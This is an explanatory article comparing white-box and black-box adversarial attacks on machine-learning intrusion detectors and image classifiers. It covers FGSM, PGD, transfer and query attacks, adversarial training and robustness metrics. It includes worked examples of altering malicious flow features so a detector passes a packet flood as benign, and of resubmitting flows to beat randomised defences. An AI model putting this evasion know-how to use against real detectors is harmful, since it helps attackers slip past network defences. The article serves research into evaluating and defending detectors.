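# White-box and black-box robustness in adversarially trained and adaptive defences, with evidence from intrusion detection

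## What are white-box and black-box attacks on an intrusion detector, and what do the defences do?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning classifier keeps labelling inputs correctly when someone alters them to mislead it. Researchers measure it by attacking the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its parameters and its defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the model's internals and works from its outputs, a substitute model, or neither. A defence can make a classifier much more robust to one kind of attack but only slightly more robust to the other. Both kinds are harder to test properly in network intrusion detection than on images, because the altered traffic must still work.

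### From packets to a verdict

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that labels network traffic as benign or malicious. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) distinguishes signature-based systems, which match traffic against stored patterns of known attacks, from anomaly-based systems, which flag departures from normal traffic and so catch new attacks but raise more false alarms. The detectors discussed here contain a classifier trained on examples of traffic.

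The classifier usually works on summaries of flows rather than raw packets. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange over one connection. Software summarises each flow as a row of numbers, such as its duration, the bytes sent each way, the packets per second, and the shortest and longest gaps between packets. The classifier turns that row into a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold, often 0.5, determines whether the flow is labelled benign or an attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. It takes 42 features per flow from UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled benign and attack traffic, rescales each to zero mean and unit variance, and passes them through a small neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

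Evasion means changing a malicious flow so that the trained classifier labels it benign. It differs from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. Everything below concerns evasion.

A feature-space attack edits the row of numbers given to the classifier, while a problem-space attack edits the packets from which the feature extractor computes that row. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, show the difference with Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by opening many connections and holding them open. Suppose the gaps between packets in a Slowloris flow range from 20 to 30 seconds, and the server drops any connection after 30 idle seconds. A feature-space attack might change the minimum and maximum gaps to 22 and 28 seconds, and the flow would still do its damage. With 18 and 32, the server would close the connection before the late packet arrived. Values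 of 26 and 24 are impossible, because the shortest gap can't exceed the longest. All three rows may fool the classifier, and an experiment that feeds rows directly to the model would then count all three as successes.

### One gradient step, and many

A model with parameters $\theta$ has a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the model gives input $x$ a score far from its true label $y$. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, while a white-box attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it. The attacker's change $\delta$ must belong to a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted perturbations, usually the box $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which lets each feature move by at most $\varepsilon$.

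The gradient $\nabla_x L$ records how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature the full distance $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

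An invented detector with two rescaled features makes the step concrete. Let $x_1$ be the packet rate and $x_2$ the mean packet size, and let the detector compute

$$z = 1.5\,x_1 - 1.0\,x_2 - 0.2$$

and report a malicious flow when $z > 0$, which is the same as a score $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ above 0.5. A flood of small packets has $x = (0.8,\ 0.2)$, so $z = 0.8$ and the score is 0.69: malicious, correctly. For a malicious flow the gradient of the standard logistic loss is $-(1-\sigma(z))$ times the weights, here about $(-0.47,\ +0.31)$, and its signs are $(-1, +1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the attacker lowers the packet rate to 0.4 and raises the packet size to 0.6. Now $z = 0.6 - 0.6 - 0.2 = -0.2$, the score is 0.45, and the flood passes as benign.

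The step lowered $z$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.0$. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for a linear model, so no other change inside the box lowers $z$ more. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the step lowers $z$ by only 0.75 and the flow stays on the malicious side, so the detector is provably safe for that flow at that budget.

Knowing the gradient spares the attacker a search over the corners of the box. With two features the box has four corners, and only one of them fools the detector at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. With 42 features it has about 4.4 trillion, and a white-box attacker can find the right one for a linear model in a single calculation. More features also help the attacker because many small changes add up to a large shift in $z$, equal to $\varepsilon$ times the number of features times their average absolute weight.

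A neural network bends, and the gradient at the starting point may mislead a few steps away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For a box, it clips each feature to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Attackers usually start from a random point in the box. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became the standard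 white-box test. Their evidence comes from two image datasets. It also assumes that the gradients are informative. A defence can defeat PGD without being robust if it makes the gradients useless while adversarial inputs still exist, which is called gradient masking.

The $\ell_\infty$ limit suits traffic poorly. Nasir and colleagues write that it preserves the meaning of the traffic, but the Slowloris flow is a counterexample. Changing its gaps from 20 and 30 seconds to 22 and 28 leaves a working attack, while changing them to 18 and 32 does not. Both changes move each feature by two seconds, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit allows either both or neither.

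### Attacking without the model

An attacker without access to the model's gradient needs another way to find the direction in which to change an input. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) sorts 59 black-box attacks on image classifiers into three families by how they find that direction.

Transfer attacks take the gradient from a surrogate, the attacker's own substitute for the target. The attacker runs FGSM or PGD on the surrogate and sends the result to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake. In the two-feature example, a surrogate with weights $(1.2, -0.7)$ gives the same step that fooled the detector, because the step depends only on the signs of the weights. A surrogate with weights $(1.2, +0.3)$ has one sign wrong, so its step lowers the target's $z$ only to 0.6 and the detector still flags the flood.

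The attacker needs to know the task, which features the detector computes, and where to find similar training data. With these, the attack requires no queries to the target. An attacker without similar data can build a training set by querying the target for labels. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service that returned only labels. They drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, generated variants over six rounds and had the service label them, for 6,400 labelled samples in all. The surrogate model they trained on these samples was only 67% accurate on real test digits, but the hosted model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial digits they computed using the surrogate.

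A score-based query attack needs only the target's numerical scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels as much as the perturbation budget allows, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the score moves towards misclassification. It stops at the first misclassification or after 10,000 queries. It never computes a gradient, so gradient masking does not stop it. The same search can also be applied to flow features, where the attacker would alter a few randomly chosen columns. Against the two-feature detector, lowering the packet rate alone takes the score from 0.69 to 0.55. The attacker keeps that change and evades the detector by also raising the packet size.

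Someone who sees only labels would have learnt almost nothing from that first change, since the verdict was "malicious" before and after. Decision-based attacks get round this by starting on the far side, from an input that the target already misclassifies or, for a detector, from a flow that it already passes as benign. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) describe in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, then repeats a cycle:

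1. Move back towards the original input by binary search until just short of the decision boundary.
2. Query a batch of random nearby points, 100 at first and more in later rounds, and average their directions, counting those that fool the model as positive and the others as negative. The average approximates the gradient direction at the boundary.
3. Step that way, and begin again closer to the original.

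Query attacks need many queries to find an adversarial image close to the original. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the median distance between the two was 0.56 after 1,000 queries per image, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000; Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000. Zheng and colleagues count an untargeted decision-based attack, one that accepts any wrong label, as failed once it passes 10,000 queries. They traced the paths of white-box and query attacks and explain the contrast by how each finds its direction. PGD, a white-box attack, computes it, while the query attack has to estimate it from samples. Their strongest query attacks shorten the search by using gradients from a surrogate model, so the families of attack overlap in practice.

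These query counts may not hold for intrusion detection. Chen and colleagues suspect that the number of queries needed depends on the number of inputs, and a flow record has 42 inputs while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so an attack on a flow record may need fewer. But the attacker may also get less feedback from each query. A NIDS that only alerts an operator returns neither a score nor a label to the sender, who must infer the verdict from a dropped connection or a blocked address.

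### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts attacked inputs into the training process. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted change $\delta$ to each example from the data $\mathcal{D}$ that most increases the loss under the current parameters $\theta$. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, training alternates between a few PGD steps that alter a batch of inputs and an ordinary update on the altered batch. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

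For the two-feature detector, Goodfellow and colleagues' analysis of linear models solves the inner problem exactly, because the worst-case perturbation always lowers a malicious flow's $z$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Training, the outer problem, then has to raise $z$ on malicious flows or shrink the weights. Suppose it cuts the weight on packet size from $-1.0$ to $-0.2$. The flood now has $z = 0.96$, the worst case at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ lowers that by 0.68, and the flow stays flagged. The detector has become robust on this flow by nearly ignoring packet size. If packet size separates other attacks from normal traffic, the detector will now miss some of those attacks even when nobody has perturbed them.

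In early work, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples, which cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. If the loss is small for every change in the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, no attack within that set succeeds, but there is no guarantee against attacks outside it. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a low training loss against PGD does not prove that the loss is small for every permitted change.

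### What "adaptive" refers to

Adversarial training ends before deployment, and the deployed model applies the same fixed rule to every flow. An adaptive defence changes its behaviour at run time according to the input or the suspected attack, for instance by sending doubtful flows to a second classifier. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. An adaptive attacker facing the two-classifier defence would search for a flow that passes both classifiers, or one that never looks doubtful enough to reach the second.

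Operators also call a detector adaptive if it is retrained periodically. Normal traffic changes as people install new applications and devices, so a model trained last year becomes outdated. Retraining fixes this, but it responds to changes that weren't meant to evade the detector, so it may not improve robustness. Nasir and colleagues use "adaptive" differently, to describe a set of weights that training adjusts for each layer of the network. Their method is therefore a form of adversarial training, not an adaptive defence.

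### Accuracy, attack success and false alarms

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs nobody has attacked. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors, and robust accuracy is accuracy on all test inputs after the attack. Chen and colleagues give the link between them:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

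If the attack success rate (ASR) covers only inputs that the model first classified correctly, a detector with 95% clean accuracy and an ASR of 40% has a robust accuracy of 57%. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, instead count every changed prediction as a success, even if the original prediction was wrong. In a two-class detector, changing a wrong prediction corrects it, so the two definitions of ASR agree only when clean accuracy is perfect. They also note that any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might have found errors that this one missed.

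For a NIDS, accuracy of either kind can hide missed attacks. If 100 of a network's million daily flows are malicious, a detector that calls every flow benign is still 99.99% accurate. An evader who gets all 100 past an otherwise perfect detector lowers its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but the ASR measured on malicious flows alone is 100%.

A defence's drawbacks show in the false-positive rate, the share of benign flows that the detector flags. On the same invented network, a detector that catches 99% of malicious flows and flags 1% of benign ones raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones a day. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, and Saini and colleagues list alert fatigue and loss of trust among the consequences of too many false alarms. If a defence raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, analysts get about 10,000 more false alerts a day, even though clean accuracy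 drops by only about one percentage point.

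## What does it mean to gain on white-box attacks and stay level on black-box ones?

Suppose a defence raises an intrusion detector's accuracy under white-box attack from 9.8% to 66.5%, but its accuracy under black-box attack only from 88.2% to 88.35%. These invented figures may mean that the defence works only against attackers who know the model, or that black-box attacks rarely succeeded even without it, which left little to prevent. Knowing how the two accuracies constrain each other helps to distinguish these explanations.

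### Why the white-box figure should be the lower one

Suppose a detector $f$ always gives the same flow the same label, and both attackers choose their change $\delta$ from the same permitted set $\mathcal{S}$.

1. Every black-box attack, whatever its method, ends with one changed flow, $x+\delta_b$, where $\delta_b$ belongs to $\mathcal{S}$.
2. A white-box attacker holds a copy of the detector, so they can run that black-box attack on the copy and arrive at the same $\delta_b$.
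3. Any flow that gets past the detector in the black-box attack can therefore get past it in a white-box attack too.
4. The white-box attacker can also use the gradient, and may find changes that the black-box attack missed.

Counting the flows that the detector still labels correctly gives

$$\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \mathcal{S}\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[f(x+\delta_b)=y\big]$$

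The left side is accuracy under the best possible white-box attack, and the right side is accuracy under the black-box attack. A flow counts on the left only if it keeps its correct label under every permitted change, whereas on the right it only has to keep that label under the one change the black-box attack makes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) accordingly describes the black-box threat model as a strict subset of the white-box one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concludes that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

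The argument depends heavily on the word "best". A published white-box figure comes from one attack, such as PGD, so it is only an upper bound on accuracy under the best white-box attack. If PGD leaves 60% of flows correctly labelled and a transfer attack leaves 50%, the true white-box figure is at most 50%. It is lower if PGD fooled the detector on any flows where the transfer attack failed. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each input against all the attacks together. They and Athalye and colleagues treat a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a sign of gradient masking. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls for tests of both kinds because of gradient masking. That advice is consistent with the ordering, which concerns the best white-box attack rather than whichever one was run.

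The argument also holds only if the two tests use the same flows and the same definition of success, and the white-box attacker has whatever data and computing time the black-box attacker has. Even then, it shows only that black-box accuracy is at least as high as white-box accuracy, not that the gain is at least as large. If 66.5% really is the defended detector's accuracy under the best white-box attack, its black-box accuracy is at least 66.5%, so it could have either fallen or risen from 88.2%.

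### Randomness and memory

Some defences add random noise to each input or pick a random component for each query, so the same flow can receive different labels on different tries. Athalye and colleagues let the white-box attacker know the distribution of this randomness but not the particular draw. The best white-box attack is then the change to a flow that minimises the probability of a correct label. A black-box attacker who makes only one submission can't reduce that probability any further.

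An attacker who keeps resubmitting the same flow to a randomised detector can eventually evade it. If the detector catches the flow with probability $p$ on each independent try, it catches all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. At $p=0.95$, that is 36% for 20 tries and 0.6% for 100. The attacker needs only the detector's verdicts, not its gradients or a surrogate model. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the effect on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The paper compared this defence with a version that reused the same noise for every query. Against an attacker who could repeat a query, the randomised version was less robust, even with 100 noisy copies per vote. A black-box attacker with many tries may therefore beat a white-box attacker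 with only one, but when both get the same number, the white-box attacker does at least as well.

Defences that remember past queries add a different complication. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) store each account's recent queries to an image classifier and cancel the account if a new query is too close to several earlier ones. Query attacks tend to trigger this rule because they send long runs of near-identical inputs. A white-box attacker searches offline and submits only the finished input, so there is no run to detect. The white-box attacker is still at least as strong, because it can submit whatever input the black-box attacker eventually finds. But the same query attack may succeed on an offline copy and fail on the live system. Such a defence can therefore gain a great deal against query attacks and nothing against white-box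 ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also measure success by the number of accounts an attacker loses, which has no direct equivalent in a white-box test.

### Three claims that share the name "trade-off"

"Trade-off" sometimes means that black-box robustness falls as white-box robustness rises. This is the only sense in which the defender gives up one kind of protection to gain the other. Such a fall can happen even if black-box accuracy stays above white-box accuracy. In the opening example, black-box accuracy could have dropped from 88.2% to 80% and still exceeded the white-box figure of 66.5%.

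People also use the word when both kinds of robustness rise but one rises more, although the defender has then given up neither. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, write down two risks that help to explain how this happens:

$$R_{adv}(\theta)=\sum_i \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(D_\theta(x_i+\Delta),y_i\big), \qquad R_G(\theta)=\max_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(D_\theta(x_i+\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

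Here $D_\theta$ is the classifier and $\ell$ its loss. In $R_{adv}$ the attacker picks the worst change for each input with full knowledge of $\theta$. In $R_G$ a single neural network $G_\phi$ produces the changes for all inputs, and it takes only the input, not the classifier's parameters. Wang and Yu consider this closer to a black-box attack. The resemblance is only loose, because the maximisation still tunes $G_\phi$ against the classifier.

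The free attacker could have chosen any change that $G_\phi$ outputs, so $R_G \le R_{adv}$. Training that lowers $R_{adv}$ therefore lowers an upper bound on $R_G$, but $R_G$ itself may hardly change if it was already far below that bound. $R_{adv}$ may remain high after training that lowers only $R_G$.

In a third use of the word, the two tests allow different changes, so the ordering does not apply to their results. With the two-feature detector from the previous section, when each feature may move by 0.3, even the best white-box attack fails on the example flood, leaving $z$ at 0.05. When each may move by 0.4, a transfer attack from a surrogate with the right signs lowers $z$ to $-0.2$ and the flood passes as benign. Someone who compared only the outcomes would conclude that the detector resists white-box attacks but not black-box ones, when the difference comes from the size of the permitted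 change.

This mistake is easy to make in intrusion detection. In a white-box test, the attacker often changes feature values within a small range. In a black-box test, the attacker may delay or pad real packets, which can change a few features by a large amount, so neither set of changes contains the other. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that, for image classifiers, it is not meaningful to compare a defence designed to resist small changes to every input value with one designed to resist unlimited changes to a few values.

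### Where the black-box gain went

Robust accuracy is clean accuracy times one minus the ASR, since the attack turns that share of the correct labels into errors and the labels already wrong still count as wrong. A fall in clean accuracy can therefore cancel a fall in ASR. The opening figures come from these inputs:

| Detector | Clean accuracy | White-box ASR | White-box robust accuracy | Black-box ASR | Black-box robust accuracy |
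|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 90% | 9.8% | 10% | 88.2% |
| Defended | 95% | 30% | 66.5% | 7% | 88.35% |

The defence did make black-box attacks fail more often. If clean accuracy had stayed at 98%, cutting the black-box ASR from 10% to 7% would have raised robust accuracy by 2.94 points, to 91.14%. But clean accuracy fell from 98% to 95%, which took away 2.79 points and left a gain of 0.15 points. That is 15 flows in a test set of 10,000, and a fresh sample could reverse it.

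There was also little room to improve against black-box attacks. The undefended detector was already 88.2% accurate under them, so a defence that stopped every one without lowering clean accuracy could have added only 9.8 points. An equally effective defence against white-box attacks could have added 88.2 points.

Small differences in clean accuracy can change which claim about a trade-off seems to apply. With a clean accuracy of 94% and the same black-box ASR of 7%, the defended detector's black-box accuracy would be 87.42%, lower than before the defence. Someone who saw only robust accuracy would conclude that black-box robustness fell, while someone who saw only ASR would conclude that it rose. Readers need clean accuracy and ASR separately to see that the defence blocks more attacks but makes more mistakes on ordinary traffic.

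For an intrusion detector, it makes sense to compute both factors on malicious flows alone and to report the false-positive rate alongside the result. Otherwise a defence that raises more false alarms and one that misses more attacks can have the same robust accuracy.

### Which attacker should count?

Whether the defence in the table is worth using depends on whether attackers have white-box or black-box access. The defence loses three correct labels per hundred unaltered flows. Against white-box attacks it gains 56.7 per hundred adversarial flows, so if all errors are equally harmful, the gain outweighs the loss once about 5% of flows are adversarial. Against black-box attacks it gains 0.15 per hundred, which raises the break-even share to about 95%. In practice, a missed intrusion may do far more harm than a false alarm, but the difference would have to be extreme for the black-box gain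 alone to justify this defence.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, doubt that designers should have to defend against a fully white-box attacker. They consider a classifier paired with a separate detector that looks for signs of tampering. They think an attacker would need a well-placed insider to learn everything about both, including the detector's threshold, and organisations have other protections against insiders. They also suspect that the requirement may be impossible to meet when the attacker knows everything and the defender knows nothing about the attacker.

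Miller and colleagues' doubt applies more to the detector than to the classifier. They accept that an attacker with good data can train a surrogate classifier, or learn one by querying the target. In their own test on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, over 80% of adversarial images from a smaller surrogate also fooled the target when any wrong label would do, and 56% did when the attacker wanted a specific one. The tampering detector is harder to copy because outsiders may not be able to see its output. They therefore propose testing against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. On CIFAR-10, about 13% of such an attacker's images both fooled the classifier and escaped detection at the perturbation size most favourable to the attacker, compared with about 25% when the attacker had full knowledge.

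Carlini and colleagues answer this kind of doubt with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and queries can't extract it. A detector's parameters fit these conditions poorly, since replacing them means retraining and the detector's answers help an attacker build a surrogate. Fresh randomness fits better, and Miller and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several defences for each input, so that even an insider can't predict which one will run. The repeated tries that Lucas and colleagues describe would weaken that protection. Carlini and colleagues argue from principle and cite no case of a leaked detector.

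For intrusion detection, the evidence about actual attackers favours those who doubt that white-box attacks are realistic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) calls white-box access "highly unrealistic" because outsiders can neither inspect nor query a deployed detector. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. Simple tactics can still work, however. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could try random changes instead of using the gradient, keeping the best one each time.

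elShehaby and Matrawy nevertheless test with white-box attacks, on the reasoning that a defence that works under such harsh conditions can only be more valuable in realistic ones. That follows from the ordering if they found the best white-box attack. They ran three attacks, all of which follow the gradient, and they attribute part of their model's robustness to gradient masking. An attacker who doesn't use its gradient might do better, with less knowledge. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, regard black-box attackers as the more realistic kind and recommend testing the whole range, with black-box results breaking the tie between defences that do equally well in the worst case.

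With surrogate models, the difference between white-box and black-box attacks is a matter of degree. A black-box ASR of 7% describes one attacker with one surrogate or one query budget. As the surrogate becomes more like the target, a transfer attack becomes more like a white-box attack, and its success rate can rise towards 30% on the defended detector and towards 90% on the undefended one. Both detectors keep about 88% accuracy against today's black-box attacker, but against a better-informed one, accuracy could fall to 66.5% on the defended detector and 9.8% on the undefended one. A defender who expects attackers to obtain good surrogates therefore has a reason to want the white-box gain, even though the black-box figure has not moved. That reason is weaker if outsiders never see the detector's training data or verdicts.

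## Does adversarial training help less against black-box attacks?

The answer depends on how one measures help. For image classifiers, adversarial training greatly increases the size of the change a white-box attacker must make to an input, but increases it much less for a black-box attacker. When both attackers have the same fixed limit on the size of the change, however, adversarial training often prevents more successful black-box attacks than white-box ones. Both results can come from the same network, and the attacker's choice of surrogate model can reverse the second result.

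### A more distant boundary, and a flatter one

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs that get one label from those that get another. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) argue that adversarial training moves this boundary further from the inputs, so every attacker has to make a larger change. They argue that it also flattens the boundary, which helps an attacker who must work out the boundary's direction from labels alone.

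A made-up two-dimensional example shows why a flat boundary helps the attacker. The original input is at the origin, and the boundary is the straight line $y = 1$. The attacker has found a boundary point at $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 away from the original, and uses queries to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary there. That direction is straight up, and following it from the origin takes the attacker to the boundary at distance 1, the smallest change that works.

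On the curved boundary $y = 1 + 0.25x^2$, the nearest point to the origin is also at distance 1. The attacker starts from $(1, 1.25)$, where the perpendicular tilts to the left. Moving from the origin in that direction, the attacker reaches the boundary at distance 1.20. Another round of estimation reduces the distance to 1.05. Each round requires a new batch of queries, so the attacker needs more queries to get close to the minimum on a curved boundary than on a flat one.

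To compare attackers, Rahmati and colleagues define the robustness gain

$$\eta = \frac{\ell_2^{\text{robust}}}{\ell_2^{\text{regular}}}$$

where the numerator is the size of the change that fools the adversarially trained network and the denominator is the size that fools the ordinary one. The $\ell_2$ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. They measured it on two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

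Their white-box attack was DeepFool, which approximates the classifier by a linear function, steps to where that function predicts the boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Over 1,000 images, it needed a change of size 0.209 on the ordinary network and 3.618 on the adversarially trained one, about 17 times as large. They then ran three decision-based attacks on 300 images that both networks classified correctly. The adversarially trained network was more robust to these attacks too, requiring larger changes than the ordinary one for the same number of queries. But the ratio was below 17, and it rose as the attacker made more queries.

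Rahmati and colleagues conclude that the less an attacker knows, the less adversarial training helps, but the lower gain does not by itself show that flatness is the cause. A query attack that stops early leaves a change larger than the minimum, and this excess pulls the gain towards 1. If the attack overshoots by 2 units on both networks, the gain is $(3.618 + 2)/(0.209 + 2)$, or about 2.5. If more queries reduce the overshoot to 0.5, the gain rises to 5.8. The same pattern would therefore appear even if both boundaries were equally easy to estimate.

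Comparing two of the decision-based attacks gives better evidence that adversarial training flattens the boundary. GeoDA and HopSkipJump both estimate the boundary's direction from labels, but GeoDA's design relies explicitly on the boundary having little curvature. The two attacks needed changes of almost the same size on the ordinary network, but on the adversarially trained network GeoDA needed much smaller changes than HopSkipJump for the same number of queries. Flattening would explain this difference, although the attacks differ in other ways and the test covers only one pair of networks.

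Flatness also helped the white-box attack. DeepFool took a median of four iterations on the ordinary network and two on the adversarially trained one, and the maximum fell from 15 to four. Fewer iterations matter more to a query attacker, who also sends fewer suspicious inputs to the target as a result. A white-box attacker saves some computing time but still has to make a change 17 times as large.

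### Sixteen models on one scale

Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, tested 16 ImageNet models with one white-box and one black-box attack. They measured robustness by how large a change halves a model's accuracy. If $D$ is the size of the change and $\eta(D)$ the accuracy that remains, they found that

$$\eta(D) = \eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D}, \qquad D_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

fits the results closely, with an average $R^2$ of 99%. (Here $\eta$ stands for accuracy, not for the robustness gain.) The half-distortion $D_{1/2}$ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The size $D$ is the root mean square change to the pixel values, on their usual scale from 0 to 255. Because the measure starts from each model's own clean accuracy, a less accurate model does not score lower merely for making more mistakes on unaltered images.

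Their black-box attack, SurFree, uses only the model's predicted labels and was limited to 5,000 queries per image. The models below are three versions of ResNet-50 (two ordinary ones, from the software libraries torchvision and timm, and the adversarially trained one) and three versions of another network, EfficientNet. AdvProp trains on adversarial examples to improve accuracy, and NoisyStudent is a form of self-training.

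| Model | Clean accuracy | White-box half-distortion | Black-box half-distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (torchvision) | 77.9% | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| ResNet-50 (timm) | 80.5% | 0.15 | 4.35 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 60.8% | 2.56 | 9.88 |
| EfficientNet | 82.8% | 0.17 | 3.56 |
| EfficientNet AdvProp | 84.3% | 0.31 | 4.35 |
| EfficientNet NoisyStudent | 82.7% | 0.19 | 2.37 |

Adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 17 to 26 times the half-distortion of the ordinary versions against the white-box attack, but only 2.3 to 3.6 times against the black-box attack. AdvProp showed the same pattern with smaller gains, a factor of 1.8 against the white-box attack and 1.2 against the black-box attack. These results agree with the finding of Rahmati and colleagues, who used different attacks.

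They also suggest that more queries would not always close the gap. On EfficientNet, SurFree reached its best result within 3,000 queries, but it still needed a change about 21 times as large as the white-box attack's.

Maho and colleagues report a negative correlation between white-box and black-box robustness across their models, with two exceptions: VGG16, an older network that scores low on both, and AdvProp, which scores high on both. Their figures support this claim only weakly. Across all 16 models the correlation is strongly positive, about 0.87, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 has by far the highest score on both measures. Without that model it is about 0.06. Dropping the two exceptions as well makes it negative, about −0.36, but with 13 models left, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

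Individual models can still gain on one measure and lose on the other. NoisyStudent's white-box half-distortion is slightly higher than the ordinary EfficientNet's, but its black-box half-distortion is a third lower. Adversarial training, in contrast, improved both measures for ResNet-50, though by very different factors.

Maho and colleagues give two incompatible explanations of what white-box and black-box robustness measure. In discussing their results, they suggest that white-box robustness shows how close images lie to the boundary and black-box robustness shows how complex the boundary is. In their conclusion, they reverse the two. Only the first version fits the idea that adversarial training moves the boundary away from images and flattens it, because the greater distance would explain the large white-box gain and the flatter shape would explain the smaller black-box gain.

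### Success within a fixed limit

Some robustness tests limit how much an attacker may change each pixel value and record only whether the attack succeeds, not how close a failed attack came. Djilani and colleagues ran this kind of test on ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 of the pixel range. They tried 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 images. Nine were transfer attacks and four queried the target, two of them with help from surrogate models. All the surrogates had ordinary training. The first experiment compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one.

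| Attack | How it finds the change | ASR, ordinary ResNet-50 | ASR, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Repeated gradient steps on one surrogate, with momentum | 57.77% | 1.53% |
| LGV | Gradients from many variants of one surrogate | 90.11% | 1.33% |
| BASES | Several surrogates, reweighted using the target's answers | 81.08% | 2.83% |
| TREMBA | A generator trained on surrogates, then queries to the target | 89.56% | 3.56% |
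| Square | Random search using the target's scores | 79.04% | 16.06% |
| AutoAttack | A standard set of attacks with full access to the model | not given | 43.84% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives LGV a success rate of 2.92% on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which would not change the conclusion. Its introduction says LGV's success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17%, but this compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a smaller network. The Square result is less certain. The paper presents 79.04% and 16.06% as the rates before and after adversarial training. However, it also reports a 79% rate for Square at a limit of 16/255 with twice as many queries, without saying which network was attacked.

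Adversarial training cut the success rates of BASES, TREMBA and LGV by 78 to 89 percentage points. It could have cut AutoAttack's rate by at most 56 points, even if AutoAttack had succeeded on every image of the ordinary network. By this measure, adversarial training helped more against these three black-box attacks than against AutoAttack, which is white-box. Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack can serve as a proxy for robustness to black-box attacks.

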